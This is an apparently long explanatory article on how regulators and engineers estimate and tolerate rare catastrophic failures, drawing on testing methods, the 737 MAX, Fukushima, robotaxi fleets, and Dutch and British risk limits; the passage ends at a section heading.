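Importance sampling is the most direct way to shorten testing. Testers choose conditions in which failures are likely, then correct for how rare those conditions are. If p(x) is the probability of a situation x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure in x is weighted by p(x)/q(x).

Suppose a driving system fails only when the sun is low and the road is wet. These conditions occur in one hour in a million, and the system fails in one in a thousand of those hours, so its overall failure rate is one in a billion. If testers simulate 100,000 hours of these conditions, they will see about 100 failures. They can then multiply the measured rate of one in a thousand by one in a million to estimate the overall rate to within about 10 percent, without billions of hours of testing.

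However, testers need to know where to look. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to predict which starting conditions would make a system fail. The finished system failed too rarely to learn from, so they trained the predictor on records of earlier, weaker versions. In a typical case, a simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 random trials, but a search guided by the predictions found a fall in about 33. In a driving simulator, guided search needed about 198 times fewer trials than random testing. This approach assumes that weak versions fail in much the same conditions as the final one, but training may remove the common failures and leave an unrelated rare one.

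Tests can miss a whole group of failures, and this can be hard to detect. If the driving system also failed every time it met an overturned truck, and it met one once in 100 million hours, its true failure rate would be 11 times the estimate. But the low-sun tests would still agree closely with one another. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that when the sampling misses one failure region, the estimate can be much too low while its apparent error stays small.

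Their remedy is to estimate a region that contains every failure and calculate an upper limit for that region's probability. The guarantee holds only if making the conditions worse never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for a shrinking gap between two cars, but much less so for a neural network that might miss a pedestrian in light fog and recognize the same person in heavy fog.

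DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026) describes a version that mixes targeted tests with ordinary ones. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, helped test it on simulations of cruise control and a small drone. The ordinary tests protect against a poor choice of targets, but if the targets miss a failure region, the ordinary tests find it no faster than normal use would. DNV says the result also depends on a realistic simulator and correct frequencies for normal conditions.

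Those requirements are hard to meet on public roads. Judging by Chen and colleagues' results, a simulator that used normal distributions for other drivers' behavior would produce far too few dangerous maneuvers. Liu and Feng add in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic. Many existing methods therefore handle only short scenes with a few moving vehicles or people.

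Importance sampling works best when engineers understand the physics and can describe the conditions with a few numbers. For a neural network that processes camera images, it can find failures that ordinary testing would miss, but the estimated failure rate may be too low if the list of failure regions is incomplete.

### Starting from other evidence

Strigini and his colleagues developed another reply, which uses the evidence developers have before a long test. He considers it more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's calculation because nobody would put a car on the road without reasons to think it safe. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses whichever other assumptions, consistent with those beliefs, give the most pessimistic result.

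Suppose careful development and proofs justify a 90 percent belief that a program has no dangerous faults at all. The assessor makes no claim about how often it would fail otherwise. Let x be the chance that a faulty version would survive t hours. After t hours without failure, the chance of another t is:

(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x)

The lowest possible value of this expression is about 0.97, so the initial belief raises the chance of another failure-free period of the same length from 50 percent to at least 97 percent. This large improvement is why Littlewood and Strigini want assessors to estimate the "probability of perfection." Proofs and careful reviews are natural evidence that a program has no faults, but they don't help much in estimating how often a faulty program would fail.

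The same belief helps much less with a claim of one in a billion. In the worst case, where a faulty program fails only slightly more often than the limit allows, reaching 99 percent confidence would take 2.4 billion failure-free hours instead of 4.6 billion. An assessor who started with 99 percent confidence would need no test, but the claim would depend entirely on that initial belief.

Conservative Bayesian inference thus depends on sound evidence for that belief. A complete proof of a short program might justify 90 percent confidence. Most neural networks do not justify such confidence, because their developers already know that the networks make mistakes. The assessor could instead start from a belief that the network's dangerous failure rate is very low, but that is itself hard to show.

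### Staged deployment

Staged deployment limits the number of people exposed to the risk while the evidence is incomplete. A company might begin with a few vehicles in one city, add more if they have no serious failures, and stop if they do. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could have less stringent requirements early in their service. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which officials should make openly instead of overstating the technical evidence.

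If a company expands use in stages, a bad system will probably fail while few copies are in use, so the company can repair or withdraw it. The stages do not make a failure less likely. For the observer who started with no opinion, a system with a million failure-free hours has a 10 percent chance of reaching 10 million, and if it does, a 10 percent chance of reaching 100 million. Its chance of getting from a million to a billion is one in 1,000, however many stages the company uses.

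Introducing a system in stages therefore works only if the first failure is noticeable and does limited harm. This is a reasonable approach for robotaxis, whose failures usually cause dents or minor injuries before one causes a death. It offers little protection if the first failure could be the disaster that the limit is supposed to prevent.

The evidence from one stage must also apply to the next. A driving record from Phoenix may be weak evidence of safety in snow, and a software update may make part of that record no longer apply. Chambers argues that every changed line of code or network parameter invalidates claims based on past operating hours, citing a July 2019 internet outage in which one faulty firewall rule at Cloudflare took down many websites. His rule is too strict, because a small change usually leaves most of a system's behavior unchanged. But a company that updates its whole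 fleet at once exposes everyone to the new version before that version has any record.

### Evidence that would settle the question for a given system

Ordinary testing could be enough for a neural network whose worst failure is classed as major. Showing that it meets the limit of one failure in 100,000 hours requires 460,000 hours of testing without a failure. If 1,000 airliners each ran the network for 10 hours a day, without letting it control anything, they would collect those hours in 46 days. The manufacturer would have to keep the network unchanged, test it in all the conditions it is to be approved for, and have an independent way to tell when an output was wrong. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Littlewood and Strigini note that as simulated testing gets faster and cheaper, the main doubt shifts to whether the test equipment can detect a failure.

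The deciding evidence for a robotaxi would be a separate count of deaths over several hundred million miles, with crashes divided by software version and road type. An independent body should choose the human benchmark before seeing the results. To show a death rate half that of human drivers, the company would need 550 million miles without a death.

A system can be assessed without statistics if its list of possible inputs is short and complete. The Safety Net for collision avoidance uses this approach, but only for the situations listed in its table.

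No available evidence could establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours for a network that reads camera images in open conditions. The most convincing case would test a simulator's predictions in stages. Its developers would publish the frozen network's predicted rates for errors expected once in 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, and an independent team would compare them with service records. A failed prediction would give the regulator good reason to reject the claim. Even if every prediction held, going from a million hours to a billion would require extrapolating by a factor of a thousand.

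## Do accidents come from causes the assessment left out?

Because no test can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, manufacturers have to calculate it from the failures they know about. The result excludes any causes they missed, and one wrong assumption can make it far too low. Critics of fixed tolerances believe much of the real risk comes from these missed causes and wrong assumptions.

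### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculated probability of disaster holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore split the true probability into two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, A means the safety argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". The analyst calculates only P(X | A).

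Suppose a manufacturer calculates that a system will fail catastrophically once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹). There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 per hour (10⁻⁴). The overall probability per hour is then:

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is one in 10 million, a hundred times the manufacturer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the overall probability would still be about one in 10 million even if the manufacturer had calculated one in a trillion.

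In their example, Ord and colleagues set both unknown inputs to 1 in 1,000, which gives just over one in a million. They accept that nobody can measure these inputs accurately, but consider 1 in 1,000 optimistic for the chance of a flawed argument. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives can depend on the arithmetic.

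An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. An assumption about how quickly pilots react is part of the model, so rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal an error in it.

A flawed argument could just as easily overstate a risk as understate it when the estimate is a middling probability, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true probability to be lower. Some doubt about an argument always remains, though according to Ord and colleagues a second, independent argument can greatly reduce it. In the example above, two arguments that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong would have a one in a million chance of both being wrong, and the overall probability would fall to about 1.1 in a billion.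 This works only if the two arguments do not share a mistaken assumption.

The airline safety record suggests that the example's inputs are too pessimistic for a typical airliner. If an airplane had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each with a true probability of one in 10 million per hour, it would crash about once in 100,000 hours. Large commercial jets have a fatal accident of any kind only about once in 20 million hours. Either their safety arguments are wrong less than 1 time in 1,000, or a wrong argument usually leads to less harm than the example assumes. But this average covers many proven designs, and a new design can be much worse.

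### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The airplane had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either one could trigger MCAS. If the pilots countered MCAS and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

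After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, reviewed Boeing's safety analysis. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. The limit for a major failure is about one in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic one. Because Boeing had not classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic did not apply, and Boeing could let one faulty sensor trigger the system.

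The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement, immediately counter it with the controls and, if it continued, follow a memorized procedure for cutting power to the stabilizer's motor. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. In real flight, a faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots.

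Boeing already had some evidence against its assumptions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expected a response within four seconds. The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the session. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

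On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. One of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors was reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS, the plane's automatic stabilizer control software, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. This time the two sensors disagreed by 59 degrees. The crew apparently cut power to the stabilizer's motor, as the procedure required, but the nose was still too low and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Judging from the flight data, the power was back on half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew had responded as Boeing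 and the FAA expected.

In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says the estimate covered 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) says 45, both for a fleet of 4,800 airplanes. The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it had told crews how to respond and expected a fix by July 2019.

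The estimate implied a small risk of another crash before July, but the second crash happened three months later. Fifteen accidents over 30 years among 4,800 airplanes is about one per 9,600 airplane-years. Fewer than 400 airplanes were in service, so they would fly about 250 airplane-years before July, with about a 3 percent chance of a crash.

The weak point was again an assumption about pilots. The FAA assumed that only 1 in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The sensor fault is known to have occurred on the two flights that crashed and on the Lion Air 610 aircraft's previous flight, whose crew landed safely. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance that at least two of these three would fail is about 3 in 10,000. Other crews may have handled the same fault without anyone reporting it, but the assumption would be plausible only if there were many of them. An FAA representative said in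 Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* that such analyses often overstate the danger, but this one probably understated it.

Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the certification had followed the rules. Boeing's engineers had recognized that one sensor could send faulty data, but relied on their judgment instead of analyzing that possibility. They had also decided that repeated activation of MCAS was no worse than a single activation. The Transportation Department's inspector general agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

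Boeing had listed the hazard behind the 737 MAX accidents, but rated its severity too low because it expected too much of pilots. If Boeing had rated the hazard catastrophic, the FAA's rules would have required a design that could survive the failure of any one sensor.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA carried out part of it in its 2024 circular on system safety, which replaced the 1988 version used for the MAX. Manufacturers should now document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, and consider what would happen if the crew responded late, incorrectly or not at all. These changes target Boeing's mistakes, but the FAA still counts a correct response as certain once reviewers find it reasonable. The new rules therefore depend heavily on how realistic the review is.

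### Fukushima and external events

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed was much higher than the plant's defenses could withstand, and it flooded the backup generators. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

A careful calculation can greatly underestimate risk if it leaves out an external event. A hypothetical plant loses outside power once in 10 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. An analyst who assumes the generators fail independently will calculate that the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if a flood that cuts the outside power and disables both generators comes once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose all power about 100 times as often as the analyst calculated, even if every figure for the generators is right.

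The same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant with four reactors about 10 kilometers to the south. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the plant avoided an accident through outstanding work by its staff and some luck. It escaped disaster partly because one outside power line survived, which meant operators could still read their instruments.

Sornette and Ayoub's later finding that external factors account for about 95 percent of nuclear risk suggests that Fukushima was not an anomaly. Yet Wheatley and colleagues traced only 13 percent of safety-relevant events at power plants to external triggers, such as natural hazards, loss of outside power and fires in auxiliary buildings. If both figures use the same definition of "external", the average external event carries more than 100 times as much risk as the average internal one. The definitions may differ, so this ratio is only rough,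 but external events are plausibly more dangerous because they can disable several safeguards at once.

The 95 percent figure also partly supports calculation, because Sornette and Ayoub obtained it by combining records of near misses with their own risk models, which are of the same general kind that plants use. Analysts can therefore include external events once they recognize that these events matter, but they will still have trouble estimating how often the largest floods and earthquakes occur.

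Some causes are missing from plants' assessments altogether. Wheatley and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that a list of accident sequences is complete. They cite a review of US plants from 2000 to 2010, which found that the plants' assessments had missed 30 percent of the near misses with a non-negligible risk of core damage. That is a large gap for an industry that has worked on such lists since the 1970s.

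### Too many kinds of surprise to fix

A driverless car can meet almost anything on a public road, whereas a nuclear plant has a fixed site and a limited set of equipment. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that no company can collect and address all the situations its cars were not trained for. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that developers might never reach acceptable safety by driving the cars and fixing each failure as it appears.

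Whether that method works depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. In two hypothetical cities, a robotaxi meets one surprise per 10,000 miles. The first city has 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. A company that drove a million miles in either city would meet about 100 surprises.

In the first city, it would meet each kind about 10 times and could fix them all. In the second, nearly all 100 surprises would be of different kinds. Fixing them would leave 99,900 kinds, so the rate of surprises would fall by only 0.1 percent.

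| Miles driven before the fixes | Fall in the rate of surprises, 10 kinds | Fall in the rate of surprises, 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | More than 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | Practically 100% | 10% |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 63% |

Real roads have both common and rare surprises. A company can therefore make its cars safer quickly at first, as it fixes the common ones, and then improve them much more slowly. Its early progress is a poor guide to how safe its cars will eventually become.

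Many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross if necessary and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A hundred ordinary features of a street can form 161,700 groups of three, though most of these would not cause a car to make a mistake.

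The example of the two cities may be too pessimistic, because one fix can cover many related surprises. Koopman's team found that a vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Training it on people in yellow raincoats might also help it recognize construction workers in yellow vests. If each fix removed 100 kinds of surprise, a million miles of driving in the second city would cut the rate by about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. But some fixes fail. Koopman cites a school district's attempt to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses.

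Many surprises are also harmless. Waymo's cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, although they must have met many situations that weren't in their training. Koopman's argument gives good reason to doubt that fixing past failures will ever make serious failures as rare as one in a billion hours, but it doesn't show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

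Robotaxi companies handle many surprises by having the car request help from a remote worker, which Koopman considers essential for now. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, the worker has enough time and information to make a good decision, and there are enough workers to handle simultaneous requests.

### Identical software across a fleet

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Waymo eventually paused its service.

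Officials examined the consequences at a city hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Fortune (2025) put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds, so the larger figure may count some cars more than once. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

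A safeguard that had worked for a small fleet became the bottleneck. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 10 hours, and each request takes half a minute to answer. Staff receive 80 requests an hour, which is less than one person's work. If a blackout makes each car ask every 10 minutes, staff receive 4,800 requests an hour, which is enough work for 40 people. A team of 10 would fall behind by 3,600 requests every hour.

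Human drivers also had trouble that day, and the city had severe traffic jams, but each driver could decide alone whether to cross an intersection. Waymo's cars ran the same software, responded to the same conditions in the same way and relied on the same group of remote workers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the blackout disrupted cellular networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could freeze hundreds of robotaxis at once.

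An average failure rate does not show whether failures happen together. In one fleet of 1,000 cars, each car might have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling each day. About one car would stall per day, and 10 or more would stall on the same day only about once in 9 million days. In another fleet of the same size, all the cars might stall together on one day in 1,000 and never stall otherwise. Both fleets have the same failure rate per car and would meet the same fixed tolerance, but the second could block a city's streets during an emergency.

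Stopping is usually safe when a single self-driving car meets a situation it can't handle. An assessor who considers one car at a time could reasonably classify a stall as minor, but hundreds of stalls at once can block ambulances and fire engines. The severity of a stall therefore depends on the size of the fleet as well as on the car.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Because the cars share software, the update spreads quickly, along with any mistake in it.

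### The defenders' reply

Defenders of fixed tolerances say certification already guards against incomplete lists of causes. The FAA tells manufacturers to look for single events that could defeat several safeguards, including fires, power loss, maintenance mistakes and the failure of a sensor shared by several systems. It also recommends safety margins for unforeseeable conditions. Once an airplane is in service, crews and airlines report incidents, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet.

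Margins are the strongest part of this reply because they can work even when the list of causes is incomplete. A structure built to carry one and a half times the greatest expected load may survive an unexpected gust. Such a margin is harder to build into a neural network, because a small or unfamiliar change in an image can have a large effect on the network's output.

The overall record also supports the defenders. In testimony about the MAX, the FAA (2019) said that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94 percent since 1997. US airlines had flown more than 90 million flights in ten years with one passenger death, so unlisted causes cannot have destroyed many American airliners in that period. But these figures exclude the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

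The MAX shows that the later safeguards can fail even when they exist. After the Lion Air airplane's second-to-last flight, the captain told an engineer about warnings of conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, but the airplane flew again and crashed. The FAA then understood the role of MCAS well enough to require a redesign, but regulators did not ground the fleet until after a second crash, which killed 157 people who would have lived if the fleet had been grounded after the first.

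Grounding can also help only if there is time between failures. The MAX airplanes shared a design flaw, but a separate sensor fault triggered it each time, so more than four months passed between the crashes. In San Francisco, one event affected the whole fleet within hours. Pausing the service kept more cars from adding to the problem but could not free those already stalled.

In all three cases, the people responsible knew about the hazard but misjudged some part of it. Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS but misjudged how pilots would respond. Fukushima's designers knew about tsunamis but misjudged how high the water could rise. Waymo had programmed its cars for dark traffic lights but misjudged how many would need help at once. Three famous cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that wrong assumptions about known hazards deserve at least as much attention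 as unlisted hazards. The critics are right that a calculated probability can be far below the real risk, even if the list of hazards looks complete.

### Records that would answer the question

Investigators could compare every accident and serious incident with the hazard assessment as it stood when the regulator approved the system. They would record whether the assessment included the cause and, if so, whether the estimates of its frequency, its severity and the human response were accurate. This would separate omitted hazards from misjudged ones. Manufacturers rarely publish their original assessments in full, so they would have to give independent investigators access to them.

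The US finding that assessments missed 30 percent of near misses does not show whether the missed or the covered events contribute more risk, because near misses can differ in how likely they are to become disasters. Suppose that a plant's assessment covered 70 of 100 near misses, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster, and missed 30, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The missed events would make up 30 percent of the near misses but 81 percent of the risk.

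The necessary probabilities are rarely available. Wheatley and colleagues wrote in 2018 that only the United States had published such analyses of nuclear near misses. The international severity scale is a poor substitute because an event that does no damage can score at most 3 out of 7, even if it had a more than 10 percent chance of becoming a major accident.

Driverless car companies could track how many surprises are of a new kind. A statistical rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. If a company recorded 500 surprises and 400 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance would be about 80 percent. If that figure stayed high year after year, Koopman's argument would look right for that company's cars.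 If it fell steadily, fixing past failures would be working. An independent body would have to define the kinds in advance, since a company could make almost any surprise look familiar by using broad enough categories.

Companies should also report how many vehicles failed at the same time and for how long. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the fleet could handle the next blackout.

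## Should the tolerated risk tighten with scale, severity and time?

Even if a manufacturer could list every cause of failure and prove the failure rate, the regulator would still have to decide whether that rate is as acceptable for ten million machines as for ten. Under a fixed tolerance, the same rate is acceptable for both. Critics want the tolerance to tighten as the fleet grows, as the worst possible accident becomes more severe, or as the years of use increase.

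### What a fixed rate allows as use grows

Suppose a reactor exactly meets the American benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. If p is the yearly probability, the chance of at least one case in T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 10⁻⁴, this is about 1 percent over a century. But 400 such reactors would have one case of core damage every 25 years on average, and a 98 percent chance of at least one in a century. Doubling the number of reactors would cut the average interval to 12.5 years unless regulators halved the rate they tolerate for each reactor. Core damage doesn't always release much radiation, so disasters would be less frequent than core damage.

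TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives a similar example for cars. Each car of a certain model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand of these cars would cause one death a century, while 10 million would cause 100 a year. The public may no longer accept this, even though the risk to each person is the same.

The larger total doesn't by itself justify a stricter limit, because the benefits grow too. If the risk is worth taking for one owner, it is still worth taking when other people buy the same car.

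A better argument is that a design improvement costs less per car in a large fleet. Suppose a €20 million redesign would halve the death rate. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, it would prevent 0.075 deaths over the cars' 15-year life, at about €270 million per life saved. In a fleet of 10 million, it would prevent 750 deaths, at about €27,000 each. The larger fleet should therefore be safer per car, even if nobody objects to a large total number of deaths in itself.

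Aviation's limit also becomes harder to defend as fleets grow. If 5,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a condition exactly at the limit of one occurrence per billion hours will occur 0.45 times on average. With 20,000 airplanes, it will occur 1.8 times. The condition would still meet the numerical limit but not the FAA's verbal definition, which requires that nobody expect it to occur even once.

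### Limits that depend on severity

Engineers can show the risk from accidents of every size on an F-N curve, which plots, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the curve should stay below it at every value of N.

The slope of the line determines how much stricter the limit is for larger accidents. Under a limit of C/N, where C is a constant, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Under C/N², it must be a hundred times rarer.

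To find the expected deaths from accidents between sizes A and 10A, one multiplies each size by its frequency and adds up the results. For a system exactly on the line, this gives:

C/N: ∫ N × (C/N²) dN = C × ln 10 ≈ 2.3C

C/N²: ∫ N × (2C/N³) dN = 1.8C/A

The first result does not depend on A, so each tenfold band of severity adds the same number of deaths. In the second, each band adds a tenth as many deaths as the band below, so small accidents account for most of the total. The table compares two lines that both allow an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years.

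| Deaths per accident | Expected deaths in 10,000 years under C/N | Expected deaths in 10,000 years under C/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.018 |

A system exactly on the C/N² line has a tail index of 2, well above the value of 1 at which the average becomes infinite. A fixed tolerance can therefore prevent rare-event dominance if the system meets it. Suppose a plant's accidents have a tail index of 0.55, like the costs of nuclear accidents. To meet the C/N² line in the table at 1,000 deaths, the plant would have to be about 800 times safer at ten deaths than the line requires. A regulator who checked only the smaller accidents, which are easier to measure, would miss a violation at 1,000 deaths.

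### The Dutch line

The Netherlands has used such a line for chemical plants and similar sites, with C equal to 10⁻³. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), a policy rule for permits in the province of South Holland, lists three points on it:

- 10 or more deaths: once in 100,000 years
- 100 or more deaths: once in 10 million years
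- 1,000 or more deaths: once in a billion years

A rate of once in a billion years is about 8,800 times lower than once in a billion hours, aviation's limit for a single catastrophic condition. No site could demonstrate such a low rate from experience, so compliance depends entirely on calculation.

TU Delft explains how a Dutch advisory committee's method leads to this line. The committee starts from the national death toll and limits the average plus k standard deviations, where a higher k means more aversion to large accidents. Suppose S sites each have a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. For rare accidents, the average is small and the standard deviation is about N√(S × p). If the national limit is B deaths a year, each site must satisfy:

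p ≤ (B/k)² / (S × N²)

With B = 3, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, the limit is 10⁻³/N². The N² comes from limiting the standard deviation as well as the average. Under the formula, four times as many sites would also cut each site's limit to a quarter, but the published line doesn't change with the number of sites.

It is also a reference value rather than a legal limit. In 1993 the responsible minister said officials should weigh it when deciding whether a development is acceptable. South Holland can approve a plant above the line, but it expects the plant to use the best available techniques and tries to keep the risk from rising.

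National policy has since moved away from the curve. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide by a Dutch network of safety specialists, says an evaluation found that the curve did not match how officials and residents thought about risk, and that planners discussed safety too late. The new system instead maps "attention areas" where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Post's *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid* (2023) gives its start date as January 1, 2024.

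A map is easier to use when choosing where to build a school, but it doesn't show how many people an accident could kill or how often. South Holland has kept the F-N calculation, partly because it identifies the scenarios that contribute most to the risk.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The result depends only on the point where a system's curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it by the most. Under the C/N line from the table, a plant fails if it exceeds the line by 10 percent for accidents that kill 100 people, even if it has no other accidents. A plant that stays 10 percent below the line for every size from 10 to 10,000 deaths passes, even though it kills more than five times as many people on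 average.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates the inconsistency with two systems, each allowed at most 1/N accidents a year that kill at least N people. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once in 10 years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people once in 100 years. Both are exactly at the limit. If an assessor considers them together, the limit doubles to 2/N. Accidents that kill at least 10 people happen 0.11 times a year in the combined system, which is only 55 percent of its limit of 0.2.

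The verdict depends on where someone draws the boundary of the system. If each system had accidents one and a half times as often, both would fail separately but pass together, at 83 percent of the limit, so a merger could make two dangerous plants acceptable on paper. If the regulator did not double the limit after the merger, two plants that were just acceptable separately would fail together.

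Evans and Verlander prefer to minimize expected disutility, the average harm from all accidents. These averages can be summed across the parts of a system, so the total does not depend on how the system is divided. A regulator can give large accidents extra weight, for example by counting 1,000 deaths in one accident as worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

The objection is correct, but to calculate the average harm, an analyst needs the frequency and size of the largest accidents, which are the hardest to estimate and may dominate the total. A limit line has the same problem for the largest accidents, but an inspector can still reject a plant that clearly exceeds the line for moderate ones. F-N lines are probably more useful as a warning that a system needs attention than as the sole basis for a decision.

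### The British limits

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are ruled out in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. Tolerable risks may continue if the operator reduces them as far as is reasonably practicable (the ALARP duty). Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available.

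| Boundary | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Tolerable risk of death for a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerable risk of death for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk of death for anyone | 1 in 1 million |
| Tolerable risk of one accident that kills 50 or more people, for a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE based the last figure on a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk from those sites just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns against applying the figure to very different hazards, such as a burst dam, and calls all these numbers guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

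At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows one accident in 2.5 million years, which makes it 500 times stricter than the British figure. That ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in safety, because a British site just under the limit must still make every reasonably practicable improvement, and a Dutch site above the line can get a permit.

The British limits on individual risk rarely determine whether a risk is tolerated, because most industries stay well below them. In 1999/2000 the risk of death for construction workers was about 1 in 21,000 a year. HSE says public concern often matters more than these limits. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing some providers of adventure activities, although the past risk of death was low.

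Under the British system, requirements can tighten over time even if the numerical risk limits stay the same. HSE expects periodic reviews of tolerable risks, and new knowledge or equipment can make a further safeguard reasonably practicable.

### One choice under four rules

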